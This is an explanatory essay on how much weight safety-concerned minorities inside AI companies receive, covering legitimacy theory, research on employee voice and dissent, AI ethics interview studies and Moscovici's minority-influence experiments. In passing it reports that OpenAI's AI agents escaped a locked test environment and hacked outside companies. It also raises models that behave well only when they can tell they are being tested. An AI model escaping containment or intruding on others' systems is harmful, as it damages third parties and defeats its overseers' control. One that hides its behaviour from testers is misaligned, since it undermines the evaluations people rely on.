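# Perceived legitimacy of safety-concerned minorities inside AI developers

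## Who the safety-concerned minority is and what legitimacy means

Some employees of companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think their employer is taking unacceptable risks, and they say so to colleagues, managers and occasionally the public. How much weight such a warning carries depends partly on the evidence behind it and partly on whether listeners think the speaker is entitled to raise the matter, which is a judgement about legitimacy. Sociologists have long studied legitimacy, and social psychologists have long studied how a few people who disagree with many others win or lose a hearing. Hardly any of this work comes from AI companies, so applying it to them takes some care, beginning with how the terms are defined.

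### The parts of an AI developer

An AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, that trains its own advanced AI models. Training starts with pretraining, in which a program with billions of adjustable numbers learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a system that answers questions, writes software or carries out tasks as its makers want. Research teams train the model, and product and sales teams bring it to customers.

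Safety teams test whether a new model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, study whether it behaves as its developers intended (the problem of "alignment"), and build safeguards. Executives set budgets and deadlines for all teams, and a board of directors oversees the executives. Release procedures differ between companies, but usually safety teams report their findings, product teams report what customers want and what rivals are about to launch, and a few senior executives decide. The board can question the decision or replace the people who made it, but it rarely makes the decision itself. A safety researcher with doubts about a release is therefore usually an adviser who has to persuade someone else.

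### Few in number, weak in power

The safety-concerned minority consists of the staff or board members who want more caution than their organisation's prevailing policy, and who are fewer or have less power than those who set that policy. The larger group often has more power, but not always. If six hundred of a company's thousand employees want a later launch date and four executives have fixed an earlier one, the six hundred are a majority but have less power over the launch.

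*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) also describes a "small cadre" of elite researchers at OpenAI and its competitors who have power despite their small number, because their employers could hardly replace them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of these researchers had openly criticised. Laboratory experiments on minorities mostly vary the size of the minority and leave out its power, which is one reason to be careful about applying their results to companies.

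The best available clue to the minority's size is an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of several AI developers published on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter asks the United States government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, above all a slowdown of AI systems that design their own successors. It does not ask any company to slow down now, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), which summarises the requests.

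akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatures on the day of publication and counted 1,134, of which 267 were anonymous. Anthropic accounted for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. The blogger Willison later gave a total of 1,324. Later still Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI and herself a signatory, wrote that she "+ 1385 others" had signed, 1,386 in all, and put this at roughly 8 to 10% of all employees of frontier AI companies. The newsletter thezvi reproduces her post, in which she says plainly that the percentage is a guess. It implies a total of some 14,000 to 17,000 people. Google alone employs many times that number, so Wang presumably had in mind only the staff who work on advanced AI.

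Even a precise percentage would be a poor measure of the minority. Those who signed the letter include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who set company policy and so are not a minority within their companies. The signatories also want different things, as The Decoder, a news site on AI, pointed out. In the comments that akrolsmir copied, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic writes that he does not think the current pace is dangerous yet, while his colleague Luke Bennett sees "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Danny Sawyer of Google fears that a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt would at least be planned. The count also misses people who thought the letter too mild, and people who agreed with it but preferred not to appear on a list, even anonymously.

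The job titles on the list show that worry about safety extends beyond safety teams. Heads of safety and alignment researchers signed, but so did Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, along with recruiters, security engineers and an account executive for the public sector. However, people outside the safety team may not be seen as entitled to voice that worry. A recruiter who objects to a training run will probably get a different reception from an alignment researcher who makes the same objection.

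### A dispute about what to do

The leaders of these companies generally acknowledge the danger. Time reported that in 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. After the July 2026 breach, according to Axios, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In September, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival companies, and Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis backed Amodei.

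A researcher who tells such an executive that AI could end in catastrophe is repeating a claim the executive has already signed. They often disagree about whether the company should delay a particular model alone while its competitors carry on. Executives have reasonable objections to doing so. The Irish Times lists several: OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public within a year, an agreement among rivals to slow down might break competition law, and Chinese companies have produced competitive models. Experts whom Nolan interviewed add that a company that slows down alone gives the lead to less cautious rivals. Many employees accept this argument. "We can't do this unless everyone does," wrote Saul Reynolds-Haertle, a signatory at Anthropic. Others think a company should refuse to run certain risks whatever its rivals do.

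Because of this overlap, colleagues can hardly dismiss a critic as a crank, since the chief executive has published the same view. But it also moves the argument from what AI systems might do, where a safety researcher has an obvious claim to speak, to competition, law, money and timing, which companies normally leave to their executives. An executive can share all of her fears and still feel that the conclusion is not hers to draw. Right or wrong, that feeling is a judgement about legitimacy.

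### What legitimacy means

Researchers on organisations use "legitimate" more broadly than in everyday speech, where it often means lawful. Most of them start from Mark Suchman's definition, which *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016) quotes. It describes legitimacy as "a generalized perception or assumption" that what an entity does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms, values and beliefs of some social system. Legitimacy therefore depends on an audience's perceptions and norms. An engineer who interrupts a vice-president to dispute a graph may be behaving properly in a research laboratory but improperly in a bank. Deephouse and Suchman later advised dropping "desirable" because it invites confusion with reputation and status. *An Integrative Model of Legitimacy Judgments* (Tost, 2011) avoids this problem by defining legitimacy as "the extent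 to which an entity is appropriate for its social context".

Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguishes pragmatic legitimacy, which rests on the audience's self-interest, from moral legitimacy, which rests on approval, and cognitive legitimacy, which rests on familiarity. A product manager may listen to a tester's report before each launch because her warnings have saved him from embarrassing recalls, because he thinks it right that testers have a say, or without thinking about it, because her report has always been on the agenda. The last case is probably the most common. According to Tost, people mostly accept the cues around them passively and start to evaluate legitimacy only when somebody contests it or an event calls it into question. A tester with a regular place on the agenda therefore has a kind of legitimacy that a colleague who writes an unrequested memo lacks, even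 if the memo is better.

These theorists were writing about organisations, for example whether customers accept a bank or a ministry accepts a food company. Deephouse and colleagues expect many of their points to hold for subjects other than organisations, and Tost's wording easily fits a person. Applied to staff inside a company, perceived legitimacy is the judgement of others in the organisation that a person or group is entitled to raise an issue and have it considered, whether or not they agree with it. This application is an inference that none of these theorists tested on dissenting employees.

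Perceived legitimacy is easy to confuse with other things, such as being right or being liked. If an engineer warns that a test environment has a hole in it, and her managers take the warning seriously, spend two days checking and find no hole, she was wrong, but they never doubted her legitimacy. Everyone may be fond of the office manager without thinking he should have a say in the next training run. Deephouse and colleagues make this distinction in theory too, tying legitimacy to appropriateness, reputation to favourable opinion, and status to group membership and honour.

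Expertise comes closer to legitimacy, because it is often a reason to give someone a hearing. But a company may hire a leading virologist, agree that she knows more about dangerous pathogens than anyone else there, and still resent her comments on a release because she has just joined. Influence also differs from legitimacy. If a star researcher threatens to join a competitor unless the launch moves to the autumn, executives may move it while regarding the threat as blackmail and without believing that he was entitled to the delay. Legal protection does not guarantee legitimacy either. A statute may forbid a company to dismiss an engineer who has written to a regulator, but her colleagues can still stop inviting her to meetings.

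### What I think, and what I think you think

Building on Max Weber, Sanford Dornbusch and Richard Scott separated the private and social sides of a legitimacy judgement in 1975. As *Legitimacy as a social process* explains their terms, propriety is a person's own belief that certain norms and procedures are desirable and appropriate, while validity concerns a felt obligation towards them. Morris Zelditch and Tost developed the distinction further, and validity came to refer to apparent agreement in the group. The version most useful for understanding a single manager defines propriety as the manager's own view that something is appropriate, and validity as the manager's belief that others around them accept it as appropriate. Bitektine and Haack, in *The "Macro" and the "Micro" of Legitimacy*, call the latter a "validity belief" and use "validity" for the consensus that the belief is about.

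When people's own opinions conflict with what they believe their group thinks (validity), they often act on the group's perceived view. Bitektine and Haack give the example of hockey fans who think little of their local team but don't say so among other fans. *Advancing the Measurement of Organizational Legitimacy, Reputation, and Status* (Haack and Sieweke, 2020) cites more systematic evidence. In one study, people's beliefs about how far their community supported saving energy predicted how much energy they saved, while their own opinions did not. In another, people who thought others were optimistic about the stock market put more money into shares, even after researchers controlled for the investors' own expectations. Households and investors differ greatly from managers in a launch meeting, and neither group had a superior watching, but the studies make it plausible that a manager's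 treatment of a critic depends on more than the manager's own opinion of her.

Suppose ten managers meet to set a release date, and an evaluation engineer, Mara, has asked for two more weeks of tests. Each manager privately thinks that Mara is careful and that the group should discuss her request properly. But each also believes that only two of the other nine agree, and none wants to be seen as holding up the release. Each would speak up for her only if four others seemed likely to join in, so nobody does. Every manager notices that the other nine said nothing and concludes that even two was an overestimate, which makes support for Mara less likely at the next meeting. Her propriety is complete, because all ten still privately respect her, but she has almost no validity, because each manager thinks the others don't.

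Haack and Sieweke call such a misperception "false consensus". They expect it to last where people have weak ties and communicate little, which is a reason not to assume it everywhere in an AI developer, since researchers there talk all day. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, a colleague wrote in a staff chat, according to The Irish Times, "It's what we've all been saying." The people in that chat knew each other's views, but managers in other departments, who were not in it, could easily have misjudged them. Talk also does not always reveal opinions, because fears about validity can keep people quiet. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, told the same reporters that people had long kept quiet in public for fear that others would see them as "too alarmist, too extreme".

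When colleagues say nothing, a manager has to infer what they think from other cues. *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler et al., 2026) studies two kinds, authorization and endorsement. In the tradition that Dornbusch, Scott and Zelditch founded, authorization roughly means support from above, and endorsement means support from peers. If the chief executive opened the meeting by asking what Mara had found, all ten managers would immediately revise their guesses about what the others think, even though they had learned nothing new about her tests.

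A show of hands would have the same effect. Haack, Schilke and Zucker (2020), in *Legitimacy Revisited*, argue that change can start when people discover what others actually believe, even if nobody's belief has changed. Some signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" had this effect in mind. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner of Google hoped that people in the various companies, and in China and the United States, would see that the others also thought a slowdown was necessary. But the signatures could only reveal opinions on what the statement covered, which did not include whether a colleague with doubts about next month's release deserves a hearing. Disclosure can also hurt the critic. If Mara's ten managers had each been polite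 to her only because they believed that the others admired her, they would have stopped being polite after a show of hands.

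## Why safety concerns lose weight inside AI developers

Mara's ten managers all respected her. Even if each had known that the others did too, she might still have lost her two weeks of tests. A manager can think an engineer is fully entitled to a hearing and still give her concern little weight because of how the company plans, measures and rewards its work. Discounting means giving a concern less weight because of who raises it or how it fits the organisation's routines. It may be a mistake or good judgement, and it can happen without ill will.

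Much of the evidence on these routines comes from AI ethics, a field that deals with harms such as biased or intrusive products. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on "responsible AI" at technology companies. These companies ranged in size from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands. The researchers had contacted more than 150 people. Many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who agreed did not want to be recorded.

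Ali and colleagues call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs". Their companies had hired them to make products less harmful but had given them little authority, so they had to win over colleagues one at a time. Most described the product teams as agreeable. Sam, who had worked at a very large company, said that nobody was antagonistic and that people just felt pressure to launch. Yet the workers' recommendations often had no effect. Ali and colleagues explain this as "decoupling", in which a company adopts a policy, and may even carry it out, but its products stay much the same.

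### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

If Mara gets two weeks for her tests, everybody can see the drawbacks. The launch date moves, the sales team has to call its customers, and a competitor may launch first. The benefit is harder to see. Suppose the delay costs $10 million, and there is a one-in-twenty chance that her tests will find a serious flaw that would otherwise do $400 million of damage. Launching without the tests then has an expected loss of $20 million, twice the cost of the delay. But in nineteen cases out of twenty Mara finds nothing, the delay looks wasted, and her next request is harder to get approved. In the twentieth she finds the flaw, the engineers fix it, and nobody can prove how much damage it would have done. So a manager who always refuses such requests will look right nineteen times out of twenty, even though refusing loses more money on average.

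James, a doctoral student, interned at a large technology company that earned its money by keeping users engaged. His team had to show that the company would lose more by leaving the platform as it was than by slowing it down, which meant predicting harm in convincing detail before it happened. He told Ali and colleagues that he never saw evidence that concrete while he was there.

The way companies judge their staff adds to the problem. Many set "North Star" metrics, a few figures such as revenue or monthly users that all teams work towards, and promotions can depend on them. Dave, who worked on trust and safety, said quarterly goals get in the way however much people want to do a good job. Early on, somebody had advised him to get the chief executive to make one North Star metric about ethics. When ethics workers gave engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score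 they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often there was no answer.

AI developers probably have the same preference for numbers. An evaluator can easily report in a launch review that a model gave useful help on 12% of test questions about dangerous pathogens. A colleague who suspects the model behaves well only because it can tell it is being tested may have a more serious concern, but will find it much harder to present.

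The same suggestion is treated as design advice early in a project but as an obstacle near release. Product managers, who controlled the time and money in these companies, often consulted the ethics staff only after engineers had trained a model and shortly before its release, when changes were expensive. Gabriel, who had a background in philosophy, thought that most of the resulting anger would disappear if the conversation started earlier.

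Some managers never hear the concern. Siva, a director outside the ethics teams, told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team. He said that launches already had reviews and metrics, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

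Frequent reorganisations also weaken the influence of people who raise safety concerns. James had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects others had already tried. Reorganisations harm an adviser more than a manager with a budget, because the adviser's influence depends largely on personal relationships. If Mara's manager moves to another department, his successor has to learn from scratch that she is careful, and so do the people who used to follow his judgement.

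Safety concerns also lose weight when the people who raise them bear the burden of proof. At James's company, the default was to carry on unless somebody produced irrefutable numbers. Suppose that competent people put the chance of a serious flaw anywhere between 1% and 20%, and that nobody can narrow the range before the launch. The company will release the model if its rule requires proof of danger to stop a launch, but will hold it back if the rule requires proof of safety to allow one. The evidence is the same in both cases, so whoever chose the rule has largely decided the outcome before the meeting begins. A rule that requires proof of danger can also reinforce itself, as it did when James's team had to provide proof but the company's systems were not built to supply the data they needed.

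Competition makes safety concerns carry less weight because acting on them seems to achieve less. If three rivals will release equally capable models within a month, a company that holds back its own model prevents at most about a month of harm. This is a reasonable argument for discounting concerns about harms that any comparable model would make possible, such as help with breaking into computer networks. But it is a poor reason to discount concerns about faults in the company's own model or test environment, because a rival's launch doesn't fix them.

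### Warnings, proposals and loyalty

Safety concerns also lose weight because they are warnings. Organisational researchers call speaking up at work "voice". In 2012, Jian Liang, Crystal Farh and Jiing-Lih Farh divided it into promotive voice, which proposes improvements, and prohibitive voice, which warns of harmful practices, incidents or behaviour. According to a 2013 summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, both challenge the status quo to benefit the organisation, but colleagues recognise that intention more readily in a proposal. A warning can make them defensive, and they may mistake it for complaining or cynicism.

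Liang and his co-authors surveyed 239 employees in China and their supervisors. Prohibitive voice, or warning about problems, depended most on psychological safety, meaning the employee's expectation that speaking up will turn out well. Feeling obliged to bring about improvements was a strong predictor of promotive voice, or suggesting ideas. If the same holds in AI developers, a company where people feel unsafe speaking up could still receive plenty of ideas but very few warnings, and its executives might conclude from the ideas that everybody speaks freely. This was a single survey in one country, and the researchers thought the Chinese setting might have affected some of the results.

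Employees who warn about problems also tend to get worse performance ratings. *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (Chamberlin, Newton and LePine, 2017) pooled earlier studies and found that prohibitive voice (warning about problems) was associated with worse job performance, while promotive voice (suggesting improvements) was associated with better performance. The correlation does not establish the cause. Managers may punish people who warn them, or people who are doing badly may see more to complain about.

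MacMillan et al. (2020) found that employees who felt close to their leaders did not give them more warnings, and that leaders did not listen better to warnings from people they felt close to. One of the researchers described both results in Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee manager relationships*.

Some ethics workers try to avoid the problem by turning warnings into proposals. Kate, whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and told them she was there to help them make a better product. This method works for any concern that has a fix. But several interviewees brought up a case where the right solution was to leave AI out of the feature, which is hard to present as an improvement to the AI. A researcher who thinks her company should not train its next model faces the same difficulty.

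Ethan Burris, a management researcher, drew another distinction, between challenging voice, which aims to change accepted policies or practices, and supportive voice, which defends them. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) examined how managers respond to each in one field study and two experiments. The Institute for PR's *Upward Communication* summarises the designs and results.

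The field study used data from store managers and their supervisors in 281 restaurants. People who voiced support got better performance ratings, and people who challenged got worse ones more often. In the first experiment, 45 business students and working professionals played a manager and read about an employee who either challenged or supported existing policy. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer, and were less inclined to accept that employee's ideas. In the second experiment, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned the supplies for a new music department in a small chain of bookshops. Challengers again got lower performance ratings and less support for their suggestions.

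The restaurant data alone could mean that weaker employees challenge more. The reading experiment makes this explanation less likely, because the researcher chose which kind of voice the raters read about. But 45 raters are too few to measure the size of the effect precisely, and none of them stood to lose anything by ignoring a good idea. Burris thought that perceived loyalty and threat explained the lower ratings. In UT Austin's *Companies That Quiet Employee Opinions Alienate Workers* (2009), he said of an earlier version of the work that challengers also came across as less competent.

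More recent research found something similar. According to the abstract in NC State University's *Why Do Leaders Like Bootlickers* (2025), the researchers argued that leaders feel threatened when employees voice challenges and give those employees less power, while they take supportive comments as a sign of shared goals. The researchers tested this in two studies, including an experiment in which each participant read one of six descriptions of an employee, according to AlphaGalileo's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line*. Kirkman, one of the researchers, said that challengers were less likely to gain power in both studies. If this happens to a safety researcher, she has less power over her own work and so fewer means of gathering the evidence her managers want.

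Burris et al. (2022) note that other studies found a positive relationship between voice and performance ratings, perhaps because supervisors reward employees who make an effort beyond their job. The findings may conflict partly because researchers asked different people. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* compares employees' and managers' views of voice, and reports that earlier studies had taken only one or the other. An engineer may think she has raised an alarm while her manager remembers a passing remark, and researchers who ask only one of them will miss the difference.

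None of these studies took place at an AI developer, and managers there might react differently for two reasons. First, companies hire evaluators to find faults, so colleagues may take an evaluator's criticism as ordinary work rather than disloyalty. This protection is only partial, since Ali and colleagues found that product teams often became defensive even towards staff whose job was to raise such concerns. Second, many AI developers have written safety policies, and a researcher who opposes relaxing one is defending existing policy, which counts as supportive voice under Burris's definitions. She may get a better hearing than a colleague who wants a stricter policy, even if both fear the same accident.

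### "Out of scope"

Managers and colleagues can also discount a concern by treating it as outside the meeting's scope. *Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) studied what gives people a "license to critique", a term from research on environmental standards in companies. That research found that a standard makes the concerns it lists respectable and implicitly rules out the others. Widder and colleagues wanted to know whether something similar happens when teams discuss AI ethics.

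Sixteen people from four existing teams took part. Two teams worked at an American technology company, one at a European streaming company, and the fourth was a group of activists who campaigned against the use of technology in policing and prisons. Each team spent an hour and a half playing *What Could Go Wrong?*, a card game in which players combine an AI product, such as autonomous food delivery, with a complication, such as a blind user or a plague of locusts. Fifteen of the participants then gave individual interviews in which they compared the game with discussions at work.

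Participants from the companies repeatedly mentioned "scope", the limits of what a team thinks it can discuss or act on. A team can rule an objection out of scope without judging it false. One woman described a colleague raising the climate effects of large language models in front of a large team. The answer was, in effect, that they were using the models because management had told them to. Engineers dismissed other concerns as "edge cases" that would never happen. Discussions tended to move quickly towards technical fixes, which left little room for asking whether to build the system at all. Some participants thought ethics was a specialist committee's job, not theirs, while others saw this division of labour as a large part of the problem.

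A participant at the streaming company also said it was hard to speak against a new technology in company meetings, where approving emojis and enthusiastic messages fill the chat during the presentation. A woman at the technology company had heard that she was "too negative at work" and now voiced disagreement only on the subjects she cared about most. This may have made her easier to listen to, but her managers no longer heard her disagreements on other subjects.

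People adjusted what they said depending on who was in the room. Several spoke more freely because no manager was present, and one woman without an engineering background doubted her own judgement when a man with twenty years of engineering experience seemed to be wrong. But hierarchy does not always silence people. One team played with its own manager, and its members said they felt no need to censor themselves. Such norms also exist outside companies. One of the activists felt obliged to make serious, critical points because her companions were so critical, and said she would otherwise have fooled around more.

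During one game, a player drew a card reading "Random Crashes" and told his team that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. The team built systems for factories and often talked about safety, but he had never mentioned it. His colleagues found the story shocking and important. Nobody had forbidden him to tell it, but apparently he had never had occasion to in an ordinary meeting.

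The freedom did not last beyond the game. One participant said that as soon as a conversation turns to people's own projects, they become defensive and stop thinking about everything that could go wrong. Widder and colleagues doubt that such games directly change products, but players may learn which of their coworkers share their worries.

The scope of an AI developer's safety policy probably affects which concerns get a hearing. If the policy lists biological weapons and computer attacks, a researcher who worries about either can fill in a form and raise the concern at a meeting. A colleague who worries that the company is moving too fast in general has no such process, and her managers can truthfully tell her that the launch review is not the place to raise it.

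Both interview studies concern AI ethics work before 2025, in companies that mostly sold something other than advanced AI models, and Widder and colleagues warn against generalising from their small sample. AI developers differ from these companies in some ways that help the safety-concerned minority. For example, their leaders have publicly acknowledged the risk of catastrophe, while Siva could hardly imagine a problem. But other differences hurt the minority, mainly the larger sums of money that depend on a launch.

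### The people who left

Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that speaking up was personally risky. Sam said that loudly calling for "more brakes" was dangerous because it was not part of the normal process. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to be the one who noticed a problem just before or after a launch and had to become a whistleblower, without protection or enough seniority to decide anything. Many participants thought that women and ethnic minorities faced more of this risk, and several mentioned Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020.

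*What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), a column in the technology newsletter Platformer, describes much the same sequence at Meta, Google and Twitter. The company hires idealistic people to build safeguards and at first gives their work priority. Executives then lose interest, commercial pressure grows and the team loses its funding. After some members protest in public, the company breaks up the team and announces that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility.

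The columnist saw the same thing beginning at OpenAI. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, and the vast majority of the staff threatened to leave unless he came back, which he did five days later. Many of them held company stakes that could be worth millions of dollars. Such stakes give colleagues a further reason to discount a call for delay, since a delay that lowers the company's value also lowers their wealth.

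Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had at first supported Altman's dismissal, left OpenAI in May 2024. Jan Leike followed him. He led the Superalignment team, which worked on how people could keep control of AI systems much more capable than themselves. Leike wrote on X that safety had come second to products at OpenAI and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI dissolved the team and divided its work among other research groups.

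In June, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. One of the organisers, Daniel Kokotajlo, accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do anything a human can. A spokeswoman for OpenAI said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". The company also set up an anonymous hotline for employees and, according to Platformer, said it was removing some of the harsher terms from its agreements.

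*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in February that researchers responsible for safety guardrails had publicly left both OpenAI and Anthropic within a single week. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic that month, and in September David Robinson published an article about leaving OpenAI. A resignation is good evidence of sincerity, because the person usually gives up a high salary and a say in the company's decisions. It is weaker evidence of how managers treated the person's concerns, because they may have ignored a sound argument or carefully considered an unsound one and rejected it.

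People who leave and explain why are also a selected sample. Suppose a hundred employees raise a concern. Eighty get a satisfactory answer, fifteen get none but stay because they need the job or hope to do better next time, and five resign and publish their reasons. Someone who reads only the five statements will think the company never listens, but someone going by the ninety-five who stayed will think almost everyone is content, as Platformer said most OpenAI employees seemed to be in 2024. The interview studies have a similar weakness, because people with strict non-disclosure agreements or strong fears were more likely to refuse, and people with no complaints may not have bothered to reply.

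### When a concern deserves less weight

A company that gave every concern full weight could hardly release anything. Managers have limited attention and must weigh possible harms against other goods, such as serving waiting customers and earning the income that pays for safety researchers. They must also consider how relevant a warning is to the decision at hand. If an engineer's objection applies equally to every model the company has built, it may be a reason to change the company's strategy, but it gives no special reason to delay a particular model by two weeks.

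Platformer's columnist sympathised with the signatories of the June 2024 open letter, but wrote that they did not connect their fears to particular products or decisions and said little about what safe development would look like in practice. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The columnist considered larger claims about future AI systems untestable for now. An executive who heard the same concerns in a meeting could respect the people raising them but still find nothing to act on.

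The signatories answered that their agreements with the company did not allow them to say more, and the columnist accepted this as a possible explanation. A claim that cannot be tested today may also become testable later. In 2024 the columnist could write that the harms from large language models had so far been more funny than terrifying. The breach by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 turned one type of warning from speculation into something engineers can investigate, though it does not confirm every earlier warning.

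Managers can also be wrong about what they would lose by taking a concern seriously. Some product teams discounted Dave's suggestions because they assumed that any change made for fairness would make their models less accurate. Dave heard this often, but the teams could have checked it, and in his experience the changes did not reduce accuracy.

How much weight a vague concern deserves therefore depends largely on why it is vague and what it would take to make it precise. If Mara cannot name a flaw because her managers have not given her two weeks to look for one, her vagueness is no evidence against her. But her managers can fairly give her objection less weight if she has had the two weeks, found nothing and still objects in the same general terms.

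## What consistency does for a minority

Mara's managers may stop listening if she keeps objecting in the same general terms, but the best-known theory of how minorities persuade treats persistence as their main asset. Serge Moscovici, a social psychologist in Paris, asked how a person or school of thought with no authority or credibility sometimes convinces everyone else. Earlier researchers had mostly explained influence by numbers, arguing that people follow a majority because they assume so many others must be right or because they want to be accepted. A minority has neither advantage. Moscovici thought it could make up for this by its style of behaviour, above all by consistency, meaning that its members hold the same position over time and agree on it among themselves.

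*Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) explains Moscovici's reasoning. Every disagreement creates a conflict that the majority wants to end. The majority has no reason to think further if the minority gives in. But when the minority refuses every compromise and seems sure of itself, some members of the majority eventually wonder whether the minority has noticed something they missed.

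### The blue slides

Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux tested this idea in 1969 with groups of six people. Everybody first passed a colour-vision test. The group then looked at 36 blue slides of varying brightness, and the members said aloud what colour they saw. Four members were genuine participants, and the other two were confederates whom the experimenters had told to give wrong answers. In some groups the confederates called every slide green, and in others they called two thirds of the slides green and the rest blue. For comparison, six genuine participants answered privately, without any confederates. tutor2u's *Minority Influence* (2021), a set of study notes for schools, gives the sample as 172 women.

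Butera and colleagues report that participants who sat with the consistent confederates said "green" in 8.42% of their answers. The share was 1.25% with the inconsistent confederates and 0.25% without any, a difference that could be due to chance. Afterwards each participant took a test alone, naming colours that changed gradually from blue to green. Only those who had heard the consistent minority began to say "green" earlier than the control group did.

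Participants who heard the consistent minority answered "green" for only 8.42% of the 36 slides, or about three slides each on average. Moscovici and his co-authors' conclusion that a minority's consistent style "insures the adoption of their point of view" is therefore much too strong. The comparison between the two minorities is more informative. The inconsistent confederates still said "green" 24 times, but they lost nearly all their influence by saying "blue" the other 12 times.

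In *Studies in social influence III*, Moscovici and Lage (1976) added groups in which four confederates faced two participants. Participants answered "green" 40.16% of the time when the majority always said "green" and 12.07% when the majority was inconsistent. With a consistent minority the figure was 10.07%, and with an inconsistent one it was 0.75%. Consistency helped both, but the inconsistent majority still had slightly more influence than the consistent minority. If the same holds in companies, an executive can change her mind about a launch date and keep much of her influence, but a safety researcher who changes hers without explanation may lose almost all of it.

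The slide results may not apply to companies, though. The participants had no careers at stake and no boss in the room, and it made no difference to them whether a slide was blue or green. They also had no reason to suspect the confederates of ulterior motives, whereas a product manager may suspect that a researcher who asks for more tests also wants a bigger team.

### Rejected in public, adopted in private

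Moscovici called the shift on the private colour test "conversion", and by 1980 he had built a theory around it. In this theory, people who disagree with a majority mostly compare themselves with the others and wonder why they don't see the same thing. They may give in publicly without looking at the slide again, so their private judgement doesn't change. When people disagree with a minority, they first assume it is wrong, and they don't want others to see them joining it. But if the minority persists, they examine the slide to check its claim. They may go on rejecting the claim in public while their private judgement moves towards it.

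Suppose Mara's manager turns down her request at the launch meeting. Three weeks later he plans the tests for the next model and includes the check she had asked for. He has never said she was right, and he may not connect the check with her. According to Moscovici's theory, she has had some influence on him, though nobody could tell that from the meeting.

In a 1985 experiment described by Butera and colleagues, Personnaz and Guillon looked for the two ways of thinking. Participants who favoured abortion rights discussed the subject with opponents who were working for the researchers. Either one participant faced three opponents or three participants faced one. The participants later listened to a recording and reported what they had thought and felt at each point. As the discussion went on, participants' negative thoughts turned increasingly to the arguments if they faced a lone opponent,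 and to their relationship with the opponents if they faced three.

The best-known evidence for conversion is also the most disputed. In the private colour test of 1969, participants might have used the word "green" more readily simply because they had heard it many times. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Minority Influence and Conversion Behavior in a Perceptual Task*, tried to avoid this problem by using afterimages. Someone who stares at a colour and then looks at a white screen briefly sees its complement, which is yellow-orange after blue and red-purple after green. The participants did not know this, so they could not adjust their answers to fit.

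The researchers tested 46 women students in Paris, each paired with a confederate. They told some that 18.2% of earlier participants had seen the slide as green, like the confederate, and told others that 81.8% had. The confederate then said "green" fifteen times in a row. Hardly anyone followed her aloud. But participants who thought she was in the minority reported afterimages closer to red-purple than before, especially after she had left the room, while those who thought she was in the majority did not. None of the students admitted to having been influenced. A second experiment with 28 students had much the same result.

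Moscovici and Personnaz called the phenomenon "more suggestive than it is firmly established", and replications by other researchers, which Butera and colleagues review, soon gave more reasons for caution. Doms and Van Avermaet, also in 1980, found the shift after both minority and majority influence. Sorrentino, King and Leo found it only in participants who were suspicious of the experiment. In 1995 Martin pointed out that much of the light from the original slide was in the green part of the spectrum, so anyone who looked at it harder would see an afterimage nearer to red-purple. When he used a purer blue, the afterimages shifted the opposite way, whether the confederate represented a minority or a majority. The most likely explanation for these shifts is that a strange answer makes people look at the slide more carefully.

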